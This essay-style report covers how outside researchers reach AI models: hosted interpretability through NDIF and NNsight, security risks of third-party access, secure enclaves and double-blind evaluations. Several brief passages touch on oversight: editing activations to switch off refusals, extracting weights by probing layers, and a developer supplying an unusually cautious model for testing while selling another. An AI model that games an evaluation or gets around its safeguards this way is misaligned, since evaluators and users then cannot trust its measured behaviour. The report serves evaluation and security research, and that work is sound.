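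Another commenter accepted the main argument but thought access for studying models mattered about as much as access for using them. This changes the order of the list, since lacking fine-tuning access is a minor inconvenience for someone who wants a coding assistant but can make an alignment experiment impossible. The commenter was fairly optimistic about fine-tuning because companies trying to rely less on trusting their own employees will have reason to build more secure fine-tuning services, which they could then offer to outsiders at less extra cost.

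### Which non-public models outsiders can reach

Access to non-public models in mid-2026 depended heavily on what an organisation did. Anthropic was providing Mythos 5 to some organisations that defend critical computer systems, but apparently to few, if any, of the safety groups in the essay's list. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards before release. Apollo Research did not have access to a version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both let vetted cybersecurity researchers apply for looser safeguards, but one commenter knew of no similar scheme for research on AI itself.

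Even evaluators with special access may not be allowed to use it for other work. The essay's author believed that METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested unreleased models, could not use the best internal models to speed up their own research. Anthropic's later decision to give six METR staff employee-like access may be an exception, depending on the terms.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the pause would last until the company had improved its filters against misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, which does not affect the models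 already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Outsiders can therefore continue to study and use Anthropic's existing models, but the pause delays their access to new ones for an unknown length of time. Free credits can't shorten the delay, because Anthropic's programme for outside researchers has not offered non-public models. The delay may hardly affect researchers who need only a stable model to study. But those who want the best available assistant, or who study behaviours that appear only in the newest models, will fall further behind Anthropic's employees if the company keeps developing and using new models internally.

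Two of Anthropic's other measures could narrow the gap slightly. The first is delaying its next model, which also delays employees' access to it. The second, which Amodei announced as an experiment, is waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Compared with a three-month delay for outsiders, that wait removes about 15% of employees' head start, and only in capabilities research. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment, so more safety research will be done by people who already have the best access.

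Anthropic can still give new models to selected outsiders during a pause on general release. One commenter on the parity essay wanted safety organisations to keep their access, but welcomed limits on public access as a possible step towards a pause in AI development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include embedded evaluators with employee-like access. That would help the evaluators a company admits, but a university group outside the arrangement would still have to wait for general release or use an open-weight model.

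## Hosted experiments on open-weight models

A university group that settles for an open-weight model can read and change anything inside it, provided the group can run the model. Services that host inference (running a trained model) for research remove the need for the group to run it themselves. Such a service keeps a large model loaded and runs many users' experiments on its internals. A commercial API also shares loaded models among many customers, but it hides the internals. On a cluster, researchers can see everything, but each has to load a separate copy of the model and keep the GPUs reserved until the work is done.

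The main example is the US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau directs at Northeastern University. The National Science Foundation funds it with a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, supplies the machines. Requests may last only a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

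### How a request travels

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, the software in which most AI researchers build models. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model, with the names and sizes of its layers but no weights, so a laptop is enough. The researcher writes ordinary code to select a layer by name and read or overwrite its values.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, this code does not run straight away. NNsight records each operation in an intervention graph, a map of what to calculate and where to attach it to the model. The model's forward pass, the chain of calculations from prompt to prediction, is already a graph of this kind:

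C = (V, A, E)

V contains values and A contains operations. Each edge in E leads from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. The researcher adds values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of edge connect these to the model. Getters, which belong to V × A′, carry a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. Setters, which belong to V′ × A, carry one of the researcher's values back to one of the model's operations.

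The combined graph cannot contain a loop. A researcher can't overwrite layer 5 with something calculated from layer 20 of the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. That experiment takes two passes, one to calculate the value from layer 20 and another to write it into layer 5.

NNsight can first test the experiment on the laptop, using placeholders that have the right dimensions but no data, which catches many mistakes. It then converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF, which queues it for the chosen model. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is spread over several GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights, and every GPU receives the whole graph. When the forward pass reaches a layer that the experiment reads or changes, NDIF assembles the layer's full value from the pieces on each GPU, runs the researcher's operations, splits the result again and continues the pass.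 The changes last only for that request, so the next user gets the original model.

The server returns only the values the researcher has marked for saving. A 1,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B produces about 4 gigabytes of intermediate values, but a researcher who wants only one probability downloads a few bytes.

NNsight has changed since the paper. PyPI's *nnsight*, the download page for the November 2026 version, describes code that runs alongside the forward pass and gets each real value when the model reaches it. Researchers therefore have to write their interventions in the order the model reaches them. The change makes the library more like normal programming, but it also affects how operators can protect a shared server.

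### Replacing one activation

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an intermediate value from one run of a model into another. The example uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". Without patching, the model continues the Louvre prompt with "Paris".

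At each layer, the model holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The experiment runs both prompts together and, at layer 5 (counting from 0), copies the list for the last token of "Colosseum" over the list for the last token of "Louvre". The model now continues the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

A researcher would also want to know how large the effect is. Suppose that the swap lowers the probability of "Paris" from 80% to 5% and raises that of "Rome" from 1% to 70%. These are invented figures, since the paper reports only the change of answer. The probability of "Rome" rises by 69 percentage points. Many researchers would instead compare the two tokens' logits:

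z_Rome − z_Paris = ln(p_Rome / p_Paris)

This difference goes from ln(0.01/0.80) = −4.4 to ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.6, a change of 7.0. Its advantage is that the scores of other tokens, such as "France", don't affect it. NDIF can compute the difference on the server and send back a single number.

The swap is evidence that, by layer 5, those 4,096 numbers carry enough information about the landmark to determine the answer. It doesn't show which of the numbers matter, or whether they already encode the city or only the building. One check is to copy the numbers from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which should leave the answer as "Paris". Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information travels, which takes 320 swaps for 32 layers and ten tokens. A safety researcher could use the same method on a pair of prompts, one that leads a model to answer honestly and one that leads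 it to lie.

### The gap in model size

NDIF's case for public funding rests partly on a survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which found that most recent interpretability papers studied weak models. They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and removed surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments, anything from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or other types of network. This left 184 papers, and for each they recorded the largest model studied and its score on the MMLU exam. Most of the recent papers used models that scored below 40%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

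The survey also found that in 2019 and 2020, the median model anyone could download was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. A later poster abstract from Northeastern, *NDIF*, reports a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier systems.

The survey has some weaknesses. All the papers come from one review's reference list, and the team estimated missing MMLU scores from models of similar size. The ratio can also grow when companies release larger models, even if researchers are moving to larger ones too. The survey also excludes work on closed models, such as Anthropic's 2024 study of the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet. It therefore describes research on open-weight models fairly well but understates the size of the models that company researchers can study.

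It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from a lack of infrastructure, since some researchers choose small models anyway. If infrastructure is the main obstacle, the models in interpretability papers should get noticeably larger now that NDIF is available. Repeating the survey on papers from 2025 and 2026 would test this.

### Speed compared with a private copy

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, both through NDIF and on a cluster node with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. The models included OPT, an older family of open models with up to 66 billion parameters. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

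| Model | Own node: loading | Own node: each run | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: each run | Run at which own node overtakes NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.33 s | 0.5 s | 1.00 s | 9th |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 1.89 s | 0.4 s | 2.74 s | 28th |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 1.99 s | 0.7 s | 2.37 s | about 114th |

For a single run on Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF took about 3 seconds and the private copy about 46. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF improves runtimes for models with about 3 billion parameters or more, but in their measurements of OPT models the run itself was slower on NDIF at every size, so the saving comes entirely from not having to load the model. Someone who loads a model once and then runs thousands of batches would finish sooner on a private node, if they had one and didn't have to queue for it.

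These timings only cover models up to 70 billion parameters. Hosting should help most with models several times larger. For those models, the realistic alternative to NDIF is often to study a smaller model, so a second or two of delay hardly matters.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals had to send the intermediate values to the researcher's computer for editing and then receive them back. The test connection carried about 60 megabytes a second, and a slower connection would presumably have widened the difference.

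A shared service slows down when it is busy. In a test with 1 to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The tested version handled requests one at a time. The team planned to combine several users' experiments in a single forward pass, which would shorten the queue.

### Models, capacity and access

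In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which seems to mean loaded and ready. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) were "warm", which probably means that NDIF has to load them before use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows an image generator and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B. There, NDIF offers to load other models on request, including checkpoints saved partway through training, which let researchers study when a behaviour first appears.

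The hardware is modest, with one node of eight H200 GPUs and six nodes of four A40s each. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 at 8 bits per weight, so the H200 node can't hold both at once. That would explain why neither is permanently loaded. Each A40 node has 192 gigabytes, enough for Llama 3.1 70B.

NDIF is free, and researchers sign up instead of competing for an award. NDIF's *Get Started* describes a short registration for a key and states that all hosted models are open for public use. These include Llama 3.1 405B, which was once available through a pilot programme. A doctoral student whom the Alignment Project would not accept as a lead applicant could therefore start an experiment on one of the largest hosted models without anyone judging the idea first. People who don't write code can use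 Workbench, a version that runs in a web browser.

Access is restricted in two ways. For models that require their developer's permission, such as Llama, users must get it through Hugging Face, the website that distributes the weights. NDIF also reserves its publicly funded machines for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, a guide to lmprobe, an independent tool that works with NDIF, describes the rule more strictly, as limiting access to US-based users. NNsight works anywhere, and it and the server software are both free, so a university abroad could set up its own version if it had the GPUs.

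NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online chat group. Neither number measures how many people use the servers, because NNsight also runs on a researcher's own machine. The papers include work on how models represent the same concept in several languages and how they reason about people's beliefs. This is basic science that may later help with alignment, but only part of it is safety research in a narrow sense.

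### What a shared server can't do

NDIF can host only models whose weights it can obtain, and its listed models have fallen behind even the open-weight frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than four times as many parameters as DeepSeek R1, and its compressed weights, at 1.4 terabytes, would not fit in the memory of NDIF's H200 node. By comparison, the publicly funded research cloud Jetstream removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and added Google's Gemma 4 31B that October, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. Jetstream offers ordinary chat access to models. Keeping old models has some value for NDIF's users, though, because it lets other people repeat their experiments.

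Shared servers are also poorly suited to long training runs. NDIF can train small additions to a model, and the paper includes code for a probe and a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights). But if the service handles requests in turn, a day-long job makes everyone else wait a day. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would need nearly six times the H200 node's memory.

Some interpretability methods fall between these cases. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler features, and training one can take activations from a billion tokens or more. For Llama 3.1 405B, a billion tokens at a single layer come to about 33 terabytes, which would take more than six days to download at 60 megabytes a second. A group training a sparse autoencoder at this scale would do better with its own allocation on a cluster, where it can store the activations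 and train on the same machines.

Running strangers' code is also risky, because an experiment could contain an endless loop, try to read another user's data or use up all the memory. The original intervention graph reduced this risk because it was a list of recorded operations on numbers, which the server could inspect before running them. A server that executes users' Python as written needs other protections, such as blocking access to files and the network, limiting each job's time and memory, and isolating users from one another. Each protection may also block some legitimate experiments.

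### Could closed models use the same interface?

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposed extending the system to closed models. Companies would let outsiders study and modify a model's internals through NNsight without giving them the weights. Bau presents this as a middle way between closed APIs, which keep knowledge of the largest models inside a few companies, and open release, which nobody can undo. Stability AI, for example, could not withdraw its image generator Stable Diffusion after people used it to make sexual images of children. A host can withdraw or update a model at any time, which Bau considers a safety benefit.

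A company would first worry that users could steal the weights. Forbidding users to read them directly would not prevent this. If a user sets one input of a simple linear layer to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is one column of the layer's weights, and repeating this for each input reveals the rest. Bau proposes combining contracts that forbid extraction with a limit on how much data leaves the server. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. If 200 users could each download 50 megabytes a day, copying the model would take 200 days even if they all worked together, which would give the host plenty of time to notice. Most patching experiments would stay far below such a limit.

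The limit does much less to protect the company's ideas. NNsight needs the model's skeleton, so unless the company hid parts of it, users would learn the number, size and connections of the model's layers. Companies treat many such details as trade secrets. A rival might also learn something useful from a few activations.

Another difficulty is that a user who can change activations may be able to switch off a model's refusals without retraining it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that transparent access could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. A company would probably want to vet users of its strongest models instead of offering free registration. The company would also have to set aside GPUs for research that brings in no revenue. The technical work may be getting easier, since NNsight now supports vLLM, a widely used program for running models efficiently.

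The company would also have to decide who runs the servers. Bau suggests disinterested third parties, starting with the National Science Foundation's service. This would make researchers less dependent on the company, but the host would need a copy of the weights. The company would have to trust the host's security or rely on hardware such as secure enclaves. If the company hosted the model itself, it wouldn't have to share the weights, but researchers would be more dependent on it.

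By 2021, Anthropic had built a similar internal system, Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code they write, so each user needs a separate copy of the model to be protected from the others. Running separate copies is expensive but workable among employees, which suggests that the main obstacles to outside access are security, cost and willingness rather than basic engineering.

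No company is known to have opened a closed model to outside researchers in the way Bau proposed. All the models NDIF lists are open-weight. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access to a closed model by any route.

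## Security risks and confidential evaluation

AI companies restrict outside access to closed models largely because they fear leaks. The worst leak would be of the weights, because the company could never take them back. A leak of design secrets, such as the model's architecture or training methods, would help a rival build something similar.

Knowledge of a model's safeguards is also sensitive. Evaluators often learn which kinds of requests still get past a company's filters, and their notes would save an attacker a lot of work. An attacker who took over the account of an evaluator with access to a helpful-only version could misuse the model without stealing any weights.

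Evaluators also have secrets, chiefly their unpublished tests. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well without having the ability or caution that the test should measure. Suppose a model responds safely to 60% of dangerous requests, and has also learned safe answers to a fifth of the prompts in a test. It will pass that fifth and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The leaks may be accidental, but an evaluator who tests a closed model through an API has to send every question to the model's owner.

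| What can be lost | Access that creates the risk | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies of the weights, or control of the servers that hold them | Keeping the weights on the company's machines, limits on data leaving them, secure enclaves |
| Design secrets | Activations, architecture, training data, internal reports | Least privilege, confidentiality contracts, on-site rooms |
| Knowledge of safeguards | System prompts, filter settings, results of earlier tests | Least privilege, secure storage, agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses |
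| Use of a model without safeguards | Helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, changes to internals | Vetting, logging, strong login checks, accounts that expire |
| Unpublished tests | Any prompt sent to the company's servers | No-logging promises, contracts, secure enclaves |

Least privilege means giving people only the access their task requires. In an on-site room, visitors work on the company's computers and leave without copies. This works for reading a confidential report over two days, but it would be a poor way to run months of experiments, especially for a researcher in another country.

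Some of these controls conflict. A company that logs every request can notice when a stranger is using an evaluator's account, but its logs then contain the evaluator's secret tests. If it promises not to keep logs, it loses one of its best ways to detect misuse, and the evaluator still has to take the promise on trust.

### The RUSI study

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map these risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May, presents the findings. The project drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, cybersecurity, government and civil society. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and experts reviewed drafts early the next year. Google supported the project. The study covers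 only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by regulators.

Hurel and colleagues describe seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the company built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

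Any of these could lead to what they call weaponisation, where someone uses the model to cause harm in the real world.

They then rated how much each of seven types of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. Permission to change a model's internals was rated the riskiest, with high ratings for tampering, bypassed safeguards, weaponisation and lingering access. Permission to read the internals was rated high for theft and accidental exposure.

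Hurel and colleagues' ratings only partly support their conclusion that ordinary queries and evaluation results are the least risky types of access overall. They rate queries as high risk for bypassing safeguards and evaluation results as high risk for accidental exposure, but give access to system settings no high ratings. The study is more convincing on the broader point that no type of access is free of risk. A company that guards its weights closely can still help an attacker by being careless with old test reports.

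A high rating doesn't mean an incident is likely. The ratings come from expert judgement, some of the threats are still hypothetical, and companies disclose few incidents. Most of the study's real-world examples did not involve evaluators. The matrix therefore works well as a checklist for planning a project, but a company can't use it to calculate whether the research is worth the risk.

The study recommends technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. For instance, credentials should expire automatically, and evaluators should pass a security assessment before they get access. Contracts should require prompt notice of a breach, and could protect researchers who act in good faith from legal claims. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls, and both sides share responsibility for the contracts.

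Beyond individual projects, Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms, and suggest Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. They also want shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and a way to pool information about incidents so that experts can revise the ratings. These proposals are sensible but general. The study does not specify how soon credentials should expire or what an evaluator must do to pass a security assessment, and a small research group would need to know both before budgeting for access.

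### One strong target or many weak ones

An intermediary could pass one security assessment and then give many small groups a secure place to work when they can't afford strong security of their own. But if the intermediary holds a copy of a model's weights, thieves have one more place to steal them from.

Whether this makes theft more likely overall depends on what would happen without the intermediary. If n groups each hold a copy, and each has an independent chance p of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is

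1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten groups hold the weights and each has an independent 2% chance of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. A single host with a 3% chance would be far safer. But if the company would otherwise have given the weights to nobody, that host adds roughly 3 percentage points to the company's own risk. These percentages are invented, since nobody has published reliable theft rates for AI labs or evaluators.

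For leading closed models, the second comparison is usually the realistic one. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret, so an intermediary that hosted such a model would be a new target for attackers. It might still replace many poorly protected user accounts, which attackers could use to misuse a model without safeguards.

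An intermediary that serves several companies is also more attractive to thieves. A break-in at a host with models from five developers could expose all five developers' models, so the host would need better security than any one of those models would justify.

Two incidents in the RUSI study illustrate the security benefits and risks of using an intermediary. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The researchers would not have needed copies if a host had run LLaMA for them. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen access tokens from an AI chatbot made by the company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected the chatbot to their customer records, so tokens from this one supplier let the thieves take large volumes of data from many organisations.

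An intermediary can avoid much of this risk by selecting and vetting researchers and leaving the company to host the model. An attacker who broke into the intermediary would then find applications and perhaps some login details, but no model weights. However, the company could see the researchers' tests. Secure enclaves can run the model and the tests on one machine without either side seeing the other's secrets.

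### How a secure enclave works

The operator of an ordinary server can, in principle, read everything in its memory. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

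An evaluation in an enclave has five steps:

1. **Start-up.** One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory.
2. **Remote attestation.** The chip signs a report of exactly which software is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the report against the software they agreed on.
3. **Encrypted inputs.** If the report matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
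4. **Execution.** The enclave runs the test once both parties have approved the code.
5. **Release.** The enclave sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients. It then shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary key.

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Each layer of software fingerprints the next before starting it, from the lowest-level code up to the program that runs the test. In a common design, the chip keeps a running value m and updates it for each layer L:

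m_new = H(m_old, H(L))

The final value depends on every layer and their order. If an operator secretly replaced the operating system, the value would change and the other party would refuse to send its data. Each user also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the signed report, which stops an operator from reusing an old report from an unmodified machine.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code into an identical program with the same fingerprint. Without them, a user can confirm that the software has not changed but cannot tell what it does.

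Enclaves originally protected one customer from a cloud company, but an evaluation has two customers who also want protection from each other. In a classic computer science puzzle of this kind, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They can both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, confirm through attestation that the enclave is running it, and enter their figures. The program reports who is richer and deletes everything else.

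Evaluating a model is harder because the code may be secret too. The developer's code can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code can reveal how answers are scored. Even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave.

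The software that coordinates these steps comes from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for working with data that organisations can't share. With its PySyft library, each party can publish a mock version of its model or test that has the right format but fake contents. The other party writes code against the mock version, and both review the code before it runs on the real model or test.

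### What users still have to trust

An enclave reduces the number of people a developer and an evaluator have to trust, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could mishandle the keys behind its certificates. Some of the lowest-level code on the chip is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild or inspect it. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to read what is inside the enclave. That holds only if the hardware and software have no serious flaws, and researchers have found several in earlier generations of enclaves.

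Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that misconfigured and faulty software led to breaches that November at two companies offering enclave-protected AI models, while the protected hardware was not compromised. An undetected flaw in shared software such as PySyft could similarly affect every evaluation that depends on it.

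The results can also reveal confidential information. A single score on a test of 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. Full answers carry much more, but an evaluator may have to read an answer to judge whether it is dangerous. The developer and the evaluator therefore have to agree on how much information can leave the enclave, since encryption doesn't determine this.

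### Trials with a stand-in model and private training data

OpenMined tested an enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions.

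Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% agreeing on what to run. The enclave hardware slows a GPU by less than 5%, so the main requirement was staff time, and a real evaluation with lawyers and security teams would need far more of it.

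The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the process together, but it tested security only weakly, because neither had put anything secret at risk and the researcher could see the model's whole structure. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon that marks a secure website.

OpenMined's project with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, dealt with training data instead of a model. An evaluator wanted to know whether a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents contained information about certain biological agents. The team used three fairly harmless agents as substitutes for dangerous pathogens: a common soil bacterium, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). EleutherAI hosted the data, which combined web text with a non-public set of relevant documents from the British institute.

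The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data, and EleutherAI reviewed the code and ran it on the real documents. The search gave more weight to words that are rare in the dataset as a whole. It flagged about 60 documents, which EleutherAI inspected before sending the evaluator a summary.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
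|---|---|---|
| subtilis (the soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

The search was good enough to answer the question of whether the material was there. It would be less reliable for showing that a dataset contains no such material, since it missed about four in ten of the relevant documents on the two viruses. The team could calculate these figures only because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator looking at a company's real training data would not know this, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy on their own data first.

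The arrangement protected EleutherAI's data much better than it protected the evaluator from deception. A dishonest host could run the search on a cleaned-up dataset or withhold awkward results. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators need assurance that the test ran as specified on the promised data. An enclave could prove that the right search code ran, but the developer would still have to show that the documents searched were the ones used for training. It could do this by recording a fingerprint of its dataset when training begins, which an evaluator could later compare with the dataset searched.

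### The double-blind tests of Gemini

In August 2026 Google announced the first tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google does not release. Google calls the tests double-blind because the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google had previously protected outside evaluators' prompts with contracts and systems that did not keep logs.

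The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran one of the tests. It used prompts that MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, had held back so that no model had ever processed them. The prompts covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, using private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

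OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the weights and prompts remained confidential in both tests. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report, describes how the system works but doesn't give scores or the number of prompts. It therefore supports the claim that the method works on a commercial model, but doesn't show how safe the model is or how large a test the system can handle.

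The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Google's engineers could not rewrite the model's code to use only public operations in the time available, so nobody outside the company could check all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders could not rebuild the system exactly because each build includes private signing keys.

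Google's role in attestation was a bigger weakness. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the report of what was running there. Google was also the developer from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts, whereas the standard argument for enclaves depends on the cloud company being a separate party with little reason to help one customer spy on another. Google is unlikely to have cheated, and cheating would have been hard to conceal from everyone involved. But an evaluator with very sensitive tests, such as a government cybersecurity agency, would have good reason to ask for a different cloud or an independent verifier.

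An intermediary does not necessarily add a target for thieves. In the tests, OpenMined supplied the software without holding a readable copy of the model or the prompts, so a thief who broke into its offices would not have found either. OpenMined is reasonably independent, but not completely. Coefficient Giving, a foundation, has funded its work on secure evaluation for several years, and Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the early funders of PySyft.

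In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test has to stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The results will inform voluntary standards, which might reduce the staff time each evaluation takes because two organisations would no longer have to negotiate every detail from scratch. The agreement is not limited to safety, since the announcement gives AI's effect on productivity as an example of what the methods could measure.

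### Exploratory research

These trials all ran a test designed in advance, but much alignment research doesn't work that way. A researcher looking for signs of deception inside a model may patch an activation, see something odd, change the code and try again dozens of times in an afternoon. If every change took as much discussion as the 2024 pilot, 20 changes would take about nine hours of everyone's time.

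Approving a set of permitted operations once, instead of each program, would make this much faster. The researcher could then combine those operations freely, and the enclave would reject anything else. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest using NNsight, the library behind the National Deep Inference Fabric, to let researchers propose experiments without learning everything about a model's structure. But many small results can add up to a lot of information, so the company would probably still want a limit on the data leaving the enclave, like the one Bau proposed for hosting closed models.

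The conflict over logging also returns when evaluators explore a model freely. In a fixed test of 1,000 prompts, the developer can approve the code without seeing the prompts, and the evaluator can do only limited damage. But someone with weeks of open-ended, private access to a model without safeguards could misuse it, and the developer would have no logs to check. Preventing misuse would then depend more on vetting, which favours established groups over newcomers.

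### White-box work at full scale

The Gemini tests used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such GPUs just to hold its weights at 16 bits each. Those GPUs would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of this traffic might reveal proprietary details even if nobody could read its contents. Trask, Messing and colleagues next aim to run evaluations on many connected machines.

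The evaluators also had only black-box access, and the enclave hid their prompts from Google. No one in OpenMined's trials read or changed a closed model's activations or fine-tuned the model. An enclave should be able to support this work, since the weights are already inside it, but white-box experiments return more information and require the developer to approve more kinds of code. Hosted open-weight models are therefore still far more useful than the access these trials offered to a researcher who studies how models represent truth.

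### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Keeping a test's contents secret stops a developer from training on them, but the developer still knows a test is taking place. It could supply an unusually cautious version of the model and sell a different one to customers. Attesting the enclave's software does not rule this out, because the developer supplies the weights later as data.

To close this gap, the enclave would have to record a fingerprint of the weights, and the servers that handle customers' requests would have to produce a matching one. The fingerprints would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and settings, since these affect how a model behaves. Parts of this already exist commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions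 of the model, software and system prompt it allows. Doing the same for a leading model would mean running all its servers in enclaves and publishing a new fingerprint with every update.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers at a May 2026 workshop discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. Besides enclaves, they considered repeating parts of a computation to check it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

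Evaluators can do a rougher check now by splitting a set of secret prompts at random, running half in the enclave and sending the other half through the public API from an ordinary customer account. If each half has 1,000 prompts, and the model responds safely to 95% in the enclave but 90% through the API, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It might have an innocent cause, such as different settings, but the developer would have to explain it. Evaluators would also have to replace the prompts sent through the API, because those would no longer be secret.

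## Privileged access for a few evaluators and who sets its terms

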